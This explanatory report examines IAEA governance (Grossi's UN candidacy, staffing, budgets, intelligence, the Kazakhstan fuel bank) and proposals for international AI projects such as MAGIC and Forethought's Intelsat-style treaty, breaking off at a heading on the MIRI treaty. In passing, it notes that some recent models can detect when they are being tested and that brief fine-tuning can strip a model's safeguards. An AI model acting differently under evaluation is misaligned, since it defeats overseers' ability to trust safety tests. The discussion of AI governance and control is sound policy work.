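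All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have a stake in Grossi's work at the IAEA, whether on Iran, the AUKUS submarines or Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, which Russia occupies and where the Agency monitors safety.

Grossi's chances looked poor by early December. In the tenth straw poll, on 30 November, seven members encouraged his candidacy and eight discouraged it, including three permanent members, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes to four, but two of the four came from permanent members. Before the poll of 20 November, *A New Twist in the Race for UN Secretary-General* (Goldberg, 2026) had counted Grossi among three real contenders. Ten days later, *The Race for Secretary General is Narrowing* (Goldberg, 2026) described a contest between Grynspan and Lana Nusseibeh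 of the United Arab Emirates. The Council had still not agreed on anyone for the term that begins on 1 January.

The ballots are secret, but only two permanent members opposed the resolutions on Iran, so at least one of the three that discouraged Grossi must have voted for the resolutions. If he had hoped to win Western support by being hard on Iran, it did not work. That doesn't prove he never tried, and nobody outside his office can know whether the campaign affected the wording of any report.

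The Statute has no rule about a Director General who seeks another post. The Board could have asked Grossi to step aside while he campaigned, since the Agency had run under an acting head for about four months after Amano died in 2019. But the Agency would then have lost its main negotiator with Iran during a war. A ban on taking certain posts for some years after leaving office would do less harm, though it might deter ambitious candidates, including good ones.

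### Whose nationals work there

On 16 November 2026, four days before the ninth straw poll, Grossi told the Board that he wanted to make Alexey Ferapontov, the deputy head of Russia's nuclear regulator, a deputy director general. Ukraine had sanctioned Ferapontov for his part in Russian efforts to legitimise the seizure of the Zaporizhzhia plant. Ukraine's foreign minister called the choice "categorically unacceptable" and pointedly mentioned Grossi's UN campaign, according to ABC News' *Ukraine criticizes IAEA plan to appoint sanctioned Russian official to senior post* (2026). Grossi replied that he was appointing a person with technical experience, not a country.

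Grossi appointed a sanctioned Russian official despite objections from Ukraine and the European Union. *IAEA defends appointment of sanctioned Russian official despite Ukrainian and EU outcry* (Digges, 2026) quotes Alexander Nikitin, a nuclear expert at the environmental group Bellona, who said that some experts suspected a deal. There is no public evidence of one. Another Russian had held the post since 2015, until the Agency suspended him in September over an unrelated ethics investigation, so a Russian successor was likely even without a UN race. The official's department promotes nuclear power and does not run inspections. But Grossi could not dispel the suspicion, because he was asking Russia for its vote at the time.

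Under the Statute, the Agency must hire above all for efficiency, competence and integrity, and then give "due regard" to members' contributions and to geographical spread. Governments treat that second requirement as an entitlement to posts. Findlay found that senior managers spent inordinate time dealing with embassies that pressed them to hire their countries' nationals, competent or not. In 2009 developing countries linked term limits for the Director General to the distribution of senior posts. The Director General makes the appointments, which gives some protection against this pressure, but he also depends on these governments for his own job.

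When Findlay wrote, about a third of professional staff had long-term contracts. The rest joined for three years, could get two two-year extensions, and usually had to leave after seven years. The UN, by contrast, built a largely permanent civil service to shield officials from their governments. An inspector who expects to return to a national nuclear agency has a reason not to offend it. But turnover also makes it harder for a government to keep loyal officials in place for decades, and former staff form a network of specialists who understand the Agency's work. Findlay thought the policy worthwhile on balance, while many Western governments wanted to change it because the Agency loses expertise.

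Some experts have closer ties to governments, which supply consultants free of charge and pay for some short contracts for their own nationals. The Agency depends on governments most when judging whether a state has worked on a bomb design. It cannot train its staff in weapons design without spreading the knowledge it exists to contain, so it relies discreetly on people from the nuclear-weapon states. The specialists who assess the most incriminating documents about an accused state are therefore likely to come from the five countries that hold vetoes in the Security Council.

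Governments can also exclude inspectors. Iran barred 38 in January 2007, a month after the Security Council first imposed sanctions. In June 2010 it barred two more, whom it accused of false reporting, and the Agency stood by their work. According to Grossi, the inspectors Iran removed in 2023 made up about a third of the most experienced group assigned to the country. Barring an inspector over a report is worse than refusing one over nationality, because it punishes the inspector for doing the job. The Agency can still have excluded inspectors work on the same case in Vienna, which limits what the state gains.

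### Who pays

The Board cannot easily use the budget to punish the staff for a single report, because it funds a two-year programme rather than inspections of individual countries. Its influence through the budget is slower. From the mid-1980s governments kept the regular budget from rising much faster than inflation, and an increase agreed in 2002 interrupted this only temporarily. NEI Magazine's *Managing expectations* reported Findlay's judgement that the agency, with a 2011 budget of $330 million, was "significantly underfunded".

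Findlay reports that the Secretariat asked for years for money to set up a small planning unit, which would have let it propose its own long-term priorities. The Board cut the request every time, and after 55 years the Agency still had no proper strategic plan. Governments may just have been saving money, but an organisation that cannot plan for itself is more likely to follow whatever its members currently want.

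A shortage in the regular budget gives more influence to anyone offering extra money. In 2023, the latest year with full figures, about 15 per cent of what the Agency received for safeguards came from voluntary contributions. Donors can choose what to support. In the Agency's aid programme for developing countries, they often picked projects the Agency could not afford, and recipients complained that donors favoured Western concerns such as non-proliferation. The General Conference approves the rules for accepting voluntary money, which limits donors' freedom, but neither the Conference nor the Board can make a donor pay for something it dislikes.

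The most direct use of funding as pressure came in 1982, when the General Conference narrowly rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation and the United States responded by suspending its participation in the Agency and its payments. It later returned, and the states behind the vote never tried again. The United States was punishing other governments, not the staff, but the staff would have run short of money if the dispute had lasted.

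A government can achieve something similar by paying late. Under Article XIX, a member loses its vote once its arrears equal two years of contributions. This rule affects small states, such as the Board member that could not vote on Iran in September 2026. The United States, which pays about a quarter of the regular budget, could fall more than a year behind without losing its vote, but the Agency would notice the shortfall within months. No rule prevents such a delay, and the best protection is that the United States usually wants the inspections to continue.

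### Evidence from other governments' spies

Inspectors can measure what is in a building, but they often need help to learn that the building exists. Governments with satellites and spies have supplied leads on Iraq, Iran, North Korea, Libya and Syria. These governments choose what to share and when, and one that wants a rival investigated has little reason to share evidence that might clear the rival.

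According to Findlay, the Secretariat tries not to rely on a single source, examines the material itself and looks for corroboration. Before its November 2011 report on Iran's suspected weapons work, the staff questioned the United States closely about its documents and drew on information from ten countries in all. Agreement among ten countries is reassuring only if they did not get their information from one another, and the Agency may be unable to establish whether they did.

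Secrecy also weakens the Agency's usual checks. The Agency cannot vet its own staff as a government would, because national authorities are unlikely to share what they know about their citizens. It therefore restricts intelligence to a small group, sometimes only the Director General and a few trusted aides. As a result, far fewer people can challenge a conclusion drawn from secret documents than an ordinary finding, which passes through several levels of specialists.

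The Agency's best-known success in testing such documents came before the Iraq war. American and British officials said that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. In early 2003 the United States gave the Agency copies of letters that appeared to record a sale by Niger. The staff compared the letters' format, contents and signatures with genuine correspondence from Niger's government. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic and that outside experts agreed.

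US Vice President Dick Cheney said publicly nine days later that ElBaradei was wrong. The invasion began that week. In July the White House conceded that the uranium claim should not have been in President Bush's State of the Union address. American search teams later found no revived nuclear programme in Iraq.

The staff could expose the forgery because they had the letters and could compare them with real ones. Accused states complain that they rarely get the same chance. When the Agency questioned Iran in 2008 about its suspected weapons work, it could show some of the documents but did not have permission to hand over copies of many. Iran called the documents forgeries. A guilty government would say the same, but an innocent one would have had no good way to prove they were forged without the letterheads, dates and signatures. The governments that supplied the documents had a reason to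 refuse to share copies, because a copy can reveal who leaked the document.

The Agency can avoid much of this difficulty by using intelligence only to decide where to look, as it did at Turquzabad. Iran could dispute Israel's motives for naming the site, but that would not explain the uranium that the inspectors themselves found there. This approach was harder in Syria because the bombed building was gone.

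### Authority built on being right

*Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* (Brown 2012) traces the Agency's development from a "super-power pawn" to a forum for many nations and then to an international authority. In Brown's account, governments kept needing the Agency's services and kept giving it more autonomy and capacity to provide them, until doing so became routine. Brown's *Nuclear Authority* argues that states now let the Agency judge matters vital to their security and that they comply with its commands.

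The first half of this argument fits the record well. ElBaradei contradicted the most powerful member state in 2003 and kept his job two years later, and the Niger letters made it harder to dismiss him as merely obstructive. Findlay reports that the Secretariat also quietly acquired some ability to investigate work on weapons design, which the Statute does not mention, without asking the Board whether it had the right to do so. It has created small units in other areas because a new division or department would need the Board's approval. Governments that trusted the staff less would probably have objected.

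Brown's claim about obedience is too strong, as the refusals by North Korea and Iran show. The staff's technical reputation helps people believe them, but a government that believes them can still refuse to let them in.

Findlay is more cautious because he thinks much depends on who the Director General is. The office has gained far more political weight than its founders intended, and a Director General can use that weight to pursue his own policy. ElBaradei wrote in his memoirs that a verdict that Iran had worked on weapons could make the difference between war and peace. Findlay believes that an exaggerated fear of another Iraq made ElBaradei too cautious about reaching that verdict. If so, no government had to put pressure on him, and stricter rules on appointments, money or staffing would not have changed his mind.

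## How does the IAEA run an asset it owns itself?

The IAEA owns a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the raw material for reactor fuel, stored at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen, in eastern Kazakhstan. It can sell this uranium to a member state that cannot buy any elsewhere. The Board set the conditions in advance under which the Director General could release it, so that no request would need a vote.

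### The depots in the Statute

The founders expected the Agency to hold far more than this. Article IX of the IAEA's Statute lets members give nuclear material to the Agency, which can keep it in its own depots. The Agency must protect what it holds from the weather, theft, sabotage and "forcible seizure", and must not let large amounts build up in any one country or region. Article VII defines "staff" to include guards.

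The Board was to control how the material was used. Donors could not reserve their contributions for a particular project. A state that wanted material had to describe its project to the Board, which would weigh the project's usefulness, finances and safety, the needs of poorer regions, and "such other matters as may be relevant". That last criterion would have let the governments on the Board refuse an applicant for reasons not on the list.

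The Agency never became an important supplier, probably in part because of the terms of Article IX. A government that sold uranium directly could choose its customers and set its own conditions, but if it gave the uranium to the Agency, the Board decided both. Suppliers such as the United States mostly dealt directly with their customers. Several studies in the 1970s and 1980s looked at shared fuel supplies again, but nothing came of them. Yudin (2011), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, attributes this largely to a lack of political will.

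### Two reserves

Interest returned because of enrichment, the process that raises the share of uranium-235 in uranium. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can, with fairly small changes, enrich it for bombs. A country that fears losing its foreign supplier has a reason, or at least an excuse, to build such a plant. In October 2003 ElBaradei called for a shared system to make supplies more certain, and by late 2007 there were twelve proposals.

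In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a private American organisation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a reserve that the IAEA would own. The offer required member states to add $100 million and the Board to approve the plan within two years. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Norway had pledged the money by March 2009. The Board took longer to approve the plan, and NTI extended its deadline three times.

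Russia offered a reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, which the Board approved on 27 November 2009. The Board approved the IAEA's own bank on 3 December 2010.

| | Angarsk reserve | IAEA bank in Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| Board vote (for, against, abstaining) | 23, 8, 3 | 28, 0, 6 |
| Owner | Russia, until delivery at St Petersburg | IAEA |
| Size | 120 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride | Up to 60 cylinders, about 90 tonnes of uranium |
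| Who pays for upkeep | Russia | Donors, with Kazakhstan covering storage |
| What a recipient pays | Recent market price | Full cost of restocking |
| Who approves a release | Director General | Director General |
| Stocked | By November 2010 | From late 2019 |

The 120 tonnes at Angarsk include the fluorine in the compound. The uranium alone weighs about 80 tonnes, so the two reserves are similar in size, and either could fuel one large reactor for a few years.

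The Angarsk reserve was ready within a year because Russia already had the uranium and paid for everything. Under the agreement, which Yudin reproduces, Russia must deliver uranium when the Director General notifies it and issue the export licences in good time. The Agency takes ownership of the uranium at the port of St Petersburg and transfers it almost at once to the buyer, which limits the Agency's liability for an accident. But Russia can end the agreement with a year's notice, and the agreement provides only for consultation if there is a dispute. The Director General can decide to release uranium from Angarsk but depends on Russia to deliver it.

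The company that stores the Angarsk reserve sells enrichment services to the states that own it. By October 2010 Kazakhstan and Ukraine each held 10 per cent of the company, which guaranteed them a share of those services. The company's founding agreement forbids Russia to share the enrichment technology with the other owners.

### The agreement with Kazakhstan

When the Board approved the bank, Kazakhstan was the only country that had offered to host it. The Board asked the Director General to negotiate an agreement, which it approved in June 2015. The terms are in the IAEA's *Accord entre l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique et le gouvernement de la République du Kazakhstan* (2017). Kazakhstan provides the building, electricity, heating and local staff, and charges the Agency one euro a year for storage. The Agency pays for the uranium, its transport and any special equipment.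 According to NS Energy, $150 million in voluntary contributions covers the first ten years of operation, so the bank does not take regular budget money away from inspections.

The Agency has legal possession of the uranium, and Kazakhstan may not search, requisition or confiscate it. Visitors need the Director General's consent, with exceptions for Kazakh regulators making inspections, the plant operator doing its contracted work, and emergencies. The operator must record each of these visits and report it to the Agency.

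Kazakhstan is responsible for safety and security at the IAEA's depot, and the guards work for Kazakhstan. The Agency may install equipment to check that nobody is stealing or sabotaging the uranium, but doing so does not make it responsible for nuclear security. The Statute, by contrast, makes the Agency responsible for protecting whatever it holds.

The Agency also depends on Kazakhstan's neighbours. According to the IAEA, the Board had to approve a second agreement, with Russia, to let the uranium cross its territory on the way to and from the bank. Dalton (2019) reported in September that the first delivery was expected within weeks, nearly nine years after the Board's vote to create the bank.

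### How a state would draw on the bank

A government that has lost its supply applies to the Agency, and the Director General checks the application against five criteria approved by the Board. As the IAEA sets them out, they require that:

- exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of low-enriched uranium to a nuclear power plant;
- the state cannot get any on the market, from another government or by other means;
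- the latest yearly safeguards report concluded that the state had not diverted declared material;
- the Board is not considering any issue about safeguards in that state;
- the state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which will cover the uranium it receives.

If the Director General is satisfied, the state signs a supply agreement and pays the full cost of refilling the bank. It must promise to use the uranium only in power-reactor fuel, and not to enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on without the Agency's consent. The plant in Oskemen then prepares the cylinders and sends them by train to a factory that can turn the uranium into fuel. A state whose fuel manufacturer had failed to supply it would still have to find another.

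The Director General keeps the Board informed but does not need its permission for each supply agreement. The 2009 resolution on Angarsk authorised the Director General to conclude and carry out supply agreements and stated that the Board did not have to approve them case by case, as the journalist Daniel Horner reports in *IAEA Board Approves Russian Fuel Bank Plan*. The Board also approved a model supply agreement for each reserve. A Director General who wanted to waive a criterion or depart substantially from the model would presumably have to go back to the Board. It is less clear whether the Board or the Director General may let a buyer enrich or reprocess the uranium, because the agreement with Russia requires only the consent of "the IAEA". The same ambiguity about who decides for the IAEA has caused trouble over submarines.

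### How much judgement is left?

The Director General can check the third and fifth criteria by looking at a report and a treaty. The first two are harder. A state might be able to buy uranium only at five times the usual price, for example, and someone would have to decide whether that counts as being unable to get it. For Angarsk, the Agency and Russia partly addressed this by favouring the applicant. Anton Khlopkov explains in Yudin's volume that a claim of disruption stands if there is prima facie evidence for it and no clear information against it. The Director General therefore does not have to establish why a supplier stopped delivering, which could require publicly blaming a member of the Board.

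The fourth criterion still lets governments influence eligibility, because it depends on whether an issue is under consideration, and even a spurious accusation is under consideration until the Board has dealt with it. Cole Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, thinks the criterion reasonably objective because a majority of the Board could reject such an accusation, but the criterion would apply until the Board did so. If South Korea had lost its uranium supply in November 2026, while China was pressing the Board over South Korea's planned submarines, the Director General would have had to decide whether the debate made the country ineligible.

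The criteria could also exclude a state that had done nothing wrong. War can cut off a country's fuel and keep inspectors away from its declared material, as it has in parts of Ukraine. The Secretariat might then be unable to conclude that nothing was diverted, which would make the state ineligible for the bank's fuel when it needed it.

An earlier draft did not require a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Goldschmidt pointed out in 2009 that the omission would have opened the bank to nuclear-weapon states and to countries outside the NPT. The final version does require one, which excludes India. India voted for the bank anyway and said it would like to be a supplier.

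A third scheme, which Britain proposed and the Board approved in March 2011, leaves the Director General almost nothing to judge. In the IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative of the United Kingdom* (2011), a supplier government promises not to interrupt exports under a commercial contract. The Director General confirms that the buyer belongs to the NPT and meets the three safeguards criteria, and nobody has to decide whether the market has failed. But the supplier may still revoke the export licence if its own published licensing standards require it, so a buyer has to trust those standards as well as the Agency.

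### Why the designers avoided a vote

The reserves are meant for a state whose supplier has cut it off for political reasons. Khlopkov explains that the supplier's government might sit on the Board and try to block the replacement supply too. It would have no veto, but it could lobby other members. Even a request with majority support might have to wait for a meeting. A government deciding whether to build its own enrichment plant also wants to know years ahead whether it would qualify for the reserves. It can get a fair idea from a list of criteria, but not from a promise that the Board will consider its case.

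The Director General's authority rests on Board resolutions, and he remains under the Board's control. Nothing in the Statute prevents a later Board from changing its mind by simple majority, though a supply agreement he had already signed would be harder to undo, because the Agency would have committed itself to the buyer. Russia's ambassador to the IAEA, Grigory Berdennikov, therefore went too far when he said in 2009 that nobody could interfere with the Director General's decision, a remark Harvey reports in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*.

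### The objections of developing states

Many developing countries suspected that the reserves were a first step towards taking away their right to enrich uranium. Some early proposals justified this suspicion. The first draft of the agreement for the Angarsk company was open only to countries without enrichment plants, and Russia dropped this condition after several states, including Australia, Canada and South Africa, refused to give up the option of enrichment. Other critics feared a cartel of suppliers. The Non-Aligned Movement held that no peaceful technology should be discouraged for being supposedly "sensitive".

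These states were right about the motive. The United States wanted fewer countries to enrich uranium, and NTI's co-chairman, Sam Nunn, openly presented the bank as an alternative to national plants. But the objectors got the wording they wanted in the plan for the bank, which says a country does not have to give up its own fuel production to be eligible for uranium. A country does not need an Additional Protocol either, although many Western governments would have liked to require one. According to Harvey, supporters could accept such modest conditions because they wanted as many countries as possible to rely on the reserves.

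The December 2010 vote makes the opposition look weaker than it was. No state voted against the bank, although eight had voted against Angarsk a year earlier. The vote lists in Horner's *IAEA Board Approves Fuel Bank Plan* show that none of those eight voted for it. Argentina, Brazil, South Africa and Venezuela abstained, Pakistan was absent, and Cuba, Egypt and Malaysia had left the Board. India and Kenya switched from abstaining to voting in favour. American lobbying helped, as did giving governments more time to consider the plan.

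### A mechanism without a customer

No state is known to have drawn on either reserve. The Secretariat designed the bank for rare use, and the commercial market has generally worked well, so this does not mean the reserves have failed. It is also hard to show that they have succeeded, because a country that buys its fuel abroad may never have wanted an enrichment plant, and a country that wants one for prestige or weapons can still build it.

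The reserves show that governments will let the Director General decide who gets a valuable material, if they can write the criteria first. But they agreed to this under easy conditions. The quantities are small, donors or Russia paid, and no government on the Board was choosing between a friend and an enemy. No Director General has yet approved a sale over the protests of a country that pays a large part of the IAEA's budget, and Russia has not yet released uranium to a government it was trying to isolate.

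The Iran case gives some reason for caution about such promises, because the Western powers came to want the Board, not the inspectors, to decide when the case was over. Governments might also want to regain their vote if a request for uranium is contested.

### Who inspects the Agency?

The drafters of the Statute saw that an Agency with its own nuclear material could mishandle it. Article XII.B therefore requires the inspectors to examine "all operations conducted by the Agency itself". They must check whether the Agency follows the health and safety rules it sets for others, and whether it does enough to keep material in its custody out of military use. If the Agency falls short on either, it must correct the failure "forthwith".

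This early internal check was fairly weak. Inspectors' findings against a state must go through the Director General to the Board, but Article XII.B does not require anyone to tell the Board about a fault at the bank. The inspectors work for the Director General, who also runs the bank. A Director General could correct a serious lapse without telling the Board, or decide that it was not serious.

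In Kazakhstan the host agreement makes up for some of this. The bank falls under Kazakhstan's safeguards agreement and Additional Protocol, so inspectors check the Agency's uranium much as they would a state's. The plant operator needs a Kazakh licence, and Kazakh regulators can inspect the store without the Director General's consent. The regulators do not work for him, but they answer to the government of Kazakhstan, and the other member states still depend on the Director General to tell them if something goes wrong.

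## What have designers of a joint AI project proposed about who directs and who operates?

The Board could write the fuel bank's rules in advance because everyone already knew what reactor fuel was for. The owners of a jointly built AI would first have to agree on its purpose, then keep revisiting that question as the system became more capable. Researchers have proposed several bodies that could do this. Of the three proposals compared below, only the plan to stop the most powerful AI from being built includes an official like the IAEA's Director General.

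### An inspector or a builder

People use "IAEA for AI" to mean two different bodies. One would inspect AI that companies and governments build for themselves, roughly as the IAEA inspects nuclear material. The other would build and run AI on behalf of its member states, which is closer to Baruch's 1946 plan for an international nuclear authority.

The board of a joint AI project would decide what its own staff should build and would then have to judge whether they had built it safely, whereas the board of an inspecting agency judges other people's conduct.

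Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes one body to monitor regulation and another to build AI. An International AI Agency would monitor how countries regulate their own AI companies, and countries whose rules it had not certified could not import advanced chips. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share benefits. A partnership of allied governments and companies, led by the United States, would train the most powerful models.

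*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the best-known proposal for countries to build AI together. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would check one another for secret projects, and the paper compares only this checking to an "IAEA-for-AI".

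Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would ban large training runs and send inspectors to enforce the ban. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligent AI built with present methods to cause human extinction. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) also proposes a body "functionally analogous, though not identical" to the IAEA, but for nearly the opposite reason. Gomes wants poorer countries to keep using models that anyone can download, with safeguards in the chips that run them.

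"CERN for AI", named after the European particle physics laboratory, is an equally loose label. Some people use it to mean a shared research network, and others mean a single project that would replace the race between companies. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as an example of control through physical concentration, since it keeps the world's largest particle collider in one place. The comparison helps less with deciding what an AI should be trained to do, because a collider does not act on instructions as an AI does.

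### What the inspection proposals take from the IAEA

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compared the IAEA with four other security arrangements and drew lessons for AI. The clearest lesson is about inspection. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections, and a secret Soviet weapons programme went undetected until defectors exposed it. They also suggest that an AI agency would need something like the IAEA's mix of board seats, with extra weight for the leading countries and the rest spread across regions.

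They are less reliable on who directs the IAEA. They make the Director General responsible for "setting the IAEA's strategic direction", although the Statute puts the Director General under the Board's control. They leave which decisions an AI agency should make, and how, to future work.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The IAEA often comes up as a model, but most of the works that discuss it also stress its limits. The agency has struggled to enforce its findings. Software is harder to track than uranium and changes faster than institutions do, and private companies lead its development. Governments also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the danger of atomic bombs was clear after Hiroshima.

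Hatz nevertheless defends the comparison because it gives people a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, cautionary examples of failed plans, and an easier way to discuss ambitious ideas. None of these benefits requires AI to resemble uranium closely. This defense is reasonable, though the review included only works that explicitly used nuclear history to advise on AI, so their authors had already decided that the comparison was worth making.

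Rost (2026) raises a more specific objection in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which rates the IAEA and five AI governance arrangements on six criteria. The IAEA scored well on accountability because its inspectors can measure physical things, such as uranium in an enrichment plant, without needing to be more intelligent than what they inspect. A test can show that an AI model has a dangerous ability, but it cannot prove that the model lacks one, and some recent models can detect when they are being tested. The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost offers the patterns in them as hypotheses.

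The objection is strong against an agency that would certify what models can do, but weaker against one that counts chips. Belfield points out that many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, while the controlled nuclear goods each have six to 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could plausibly track chips in roughly the way the IAEA tracks plutonium.

A joint AI project would not need inspectors to gain access to its own laboratory. But Rost argues that even full access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and training records does not reveal everything the model might do. The project's board would therefore be relying on reports from staff who were themselves unsure how the model might behave.

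### Six decisions a joint project would face

The table separates what governments would choose from what engineers would work out. The last column lists the questions neither group could settle alone.

| Decision | Choice of purpose | Engineering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the alignment target | Whose instructions the AI follows, which values it weighs and what it refuses | How to train it and test whether it complies | How to word the target, and what the AI does when two rules conflict |
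| Train a larger model | How much risk and money greater ability is worth | The size of the run, the data and the method | How much evidence of safety to require first |
| Give access | Which states, companies and people may use it, and at what price | Accounts, security and protection of the weights | Whether a particular user is secure enough |
| Bar uses | Which uses to forbid, such as certain weapons or surveillance | Filters and monitoring | How many legitimate users to turn away in order to stop a dangerous one |
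| Deploy | Which remaining risks are acceptable in return for the benefits | Tests and safeguards | Whether uncertain test results are good enough |
| Halt | Which dangers justify losing the service | Detecting a fault and shutting the system down safely | How strong a warning must be before anyone acts on it |

The alignment target is the set of goals, values and limits that developers train an AI to follow. Suppose the member governments agree that the AI must not be loyal to any single country, and one member's finance ministry then asks it to help plan trade sanctions against another member. The AI could help, refuse, or help only with information that both countries could get. If the governments have not told the engineers which response to reward in training, the engineers will have to choose. The IAEA staff negotiating over nuclear submarines are in a similar position.

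Deciding whether to train a larger model requires a judgment about how much uncertainty is tolerable, even though it looks more like an engineering decision. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, so engineers cannot give governments a dependable forecast. A government that fears falling behind a rival may accept more uncertainty than one that fears an accident.

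Decisions about access also affect whether the project can enforce its bans on certain uses. If it keeps the weights and lets customers send requests to the model, it can refuse some requests and close accounts, but it loses most of that control if it hands over the weights. According to Gomes, the UK's AI Security Institute found in 2025 that a few dozen training examples could remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Governments that voted to release the weights could therefore undo their own earlier vote on what the AI must refuse.

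For decisions like these, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests simple majorities when the risk is low and the project can reverse the decision, and larger majorities when it may not be able to. The paper concerns a national project with a safety board that would get its authority from the US Congress. Releasing weights would clearly need the larger majority, since nobody can recall every copy. A halt would usually need only a simple majority, because the project can restart a paused training run. The paper would also limit the board to technical safety as far as possible, so that it did not acquire too much power. That is a sensible aim, but the last column of the table shows how often a safety judgement includes a political one.

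### MAGIC

The MAGIC paper describes in detail what the consortium would do. Members would prohibit everyone else from using more than about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. MAGIC would start with systems about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe before making more capable ones. If it could not prove a system safe, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. It would work in a highly secure facility, possibly in a neutral country such as Singapore, and distribute the benefits among its members.

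The paper does not name a governing body, a voting rule or a technical head, so it does not cover what that head could do without a vote or how members could remove one. Hausenloy and colleagues openly set aside political feasibility and the rules needed to enforce the ban, so some gaps are understandable. But the plan's most important safeguard is that MAGIC stops when it lacks proof of safety, and the paper does not specify who would decide that the proof was missing. MAGIC's scientists would be judging their own work, while governments would be ruling on a mathematical or experimental argument that few of their ambassadors could follow.

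*Taking control* (2023), which also proposes MAGIC, would let development proceed once "world leaders and AI experts" had determined that it was safe and beneficial. The paper does not specify whose view would prevail if the leaders and experts disagreed.

Hausenloy and colleagues also note that wide participation may conflict with security. They would let many countries join the ban and share the benefits while admitting fewer to the most advanced research. A country excluded from that research would have given up its own AI programme in return for the work of a laboratory it could not see into. It would have good reason to ask for a vote on how the laboratory was run.

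### Intelsat for AGI

The research organisation Forethought has proposed the fullest voting rules for a joint builder. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) bases them on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global communications satellite system. An American company, COMSAT, managed the system and hired other companies to develop the technology. An international committee supervised COMSAT, with votes in proportion to each member's expected use of the system.

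The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent of the total, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so if all three sided with the United States, European governments could delay a launch but not prevent it. In practice, the committee made most decisions unanimously.

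The allies accepted these terms partly because they were temporary. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40 per cent, and Intelsat took over its own management from COMSAT over the following years.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) draws on this history to propose a joint project, and includes a draft treaty. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could join later. A board of governors would represent every country with more than 1 per cent of the investment. The project would hire one or more companies to build the AI, and members would agree not to train rival frontier models.

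Under Forethought's proposal, countries would vote in proportion to their shares in the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent, the other founders 15 per cent between them, and countries that kept to the rules 10 per cent. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would have no votes. A simple majority would settle ordinary questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Forethought wants the Americans to "call the shots day to day" while other countries have real influence over a small number of decisions. It thinks this would make the project quicker and more acceptable in Washington.

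Major decisions would require two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include limits on the alignment target, the choice of company, deployment and the release of weights. One limit in the draft treaty would prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country or person.

The plan contains two versions of this rule, and they give the allies very different amounts of power. The summary also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine, but the treaty text omits this condition. Under the treaty text, the United States could pass a major decision without any other founder's support if later members held enough of the remaining shares and voted for it.

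The United States might even reach two-thirds on its own. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, only 77 per cent of the shares could carry votes, and the 52 per cent held by the United States would be 67.5 per cent of those, slightly more than two-thirds. The draft does not specify whether shares without votes count towards the total. If they do not, the condition about founding members would be the allies' only voting protection on the alignment target.

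Training a larger model is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could apparently order it alone. A safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes could limit this, depending on its terms. A halt is not on the list either, but the plan puts kill switches in the project's data centres and gives the leaders of all the founding members access to them. It does not specify whether one government could use a switch alone. If so, New Zealand could stop a training run despite having almost no say over starting one.

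The plan has no technical head, so it neither lists powers that such a person could use without a vote nor sets out a procedure for removal from the post. A company selected by a two-thirds vote would do the technical work, but the draft has no procedure for dismissing it and no clause protecting its engineers from instructions by the government of the country where they work. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States. Forethought's protections against an American takeover are mostly physical, namely the switches and, if technically possible, splitting the encrypted weights among the nine founders so that six would have to agree to unlock them.

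Forethought concedes that such a small group of founders would be unrepresentative and unfair to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to give other countries any control. But one of the works Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American nuclear dominance permanent, and China could see an American majority in the same way.

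The temporary terms may also be worth less to the allies than they were in 1964. Everyone then expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the allies could expect to bargain from a stronger position later. Forethought proposes replacing its interim treaty within five years of AGI's arrival, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. By then the United States, which would have the most control over the AI, might be much further ahead, and Forethought acknowledges that a growing lead could make it less willing to give up influence.

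### The MIRI draft treaty

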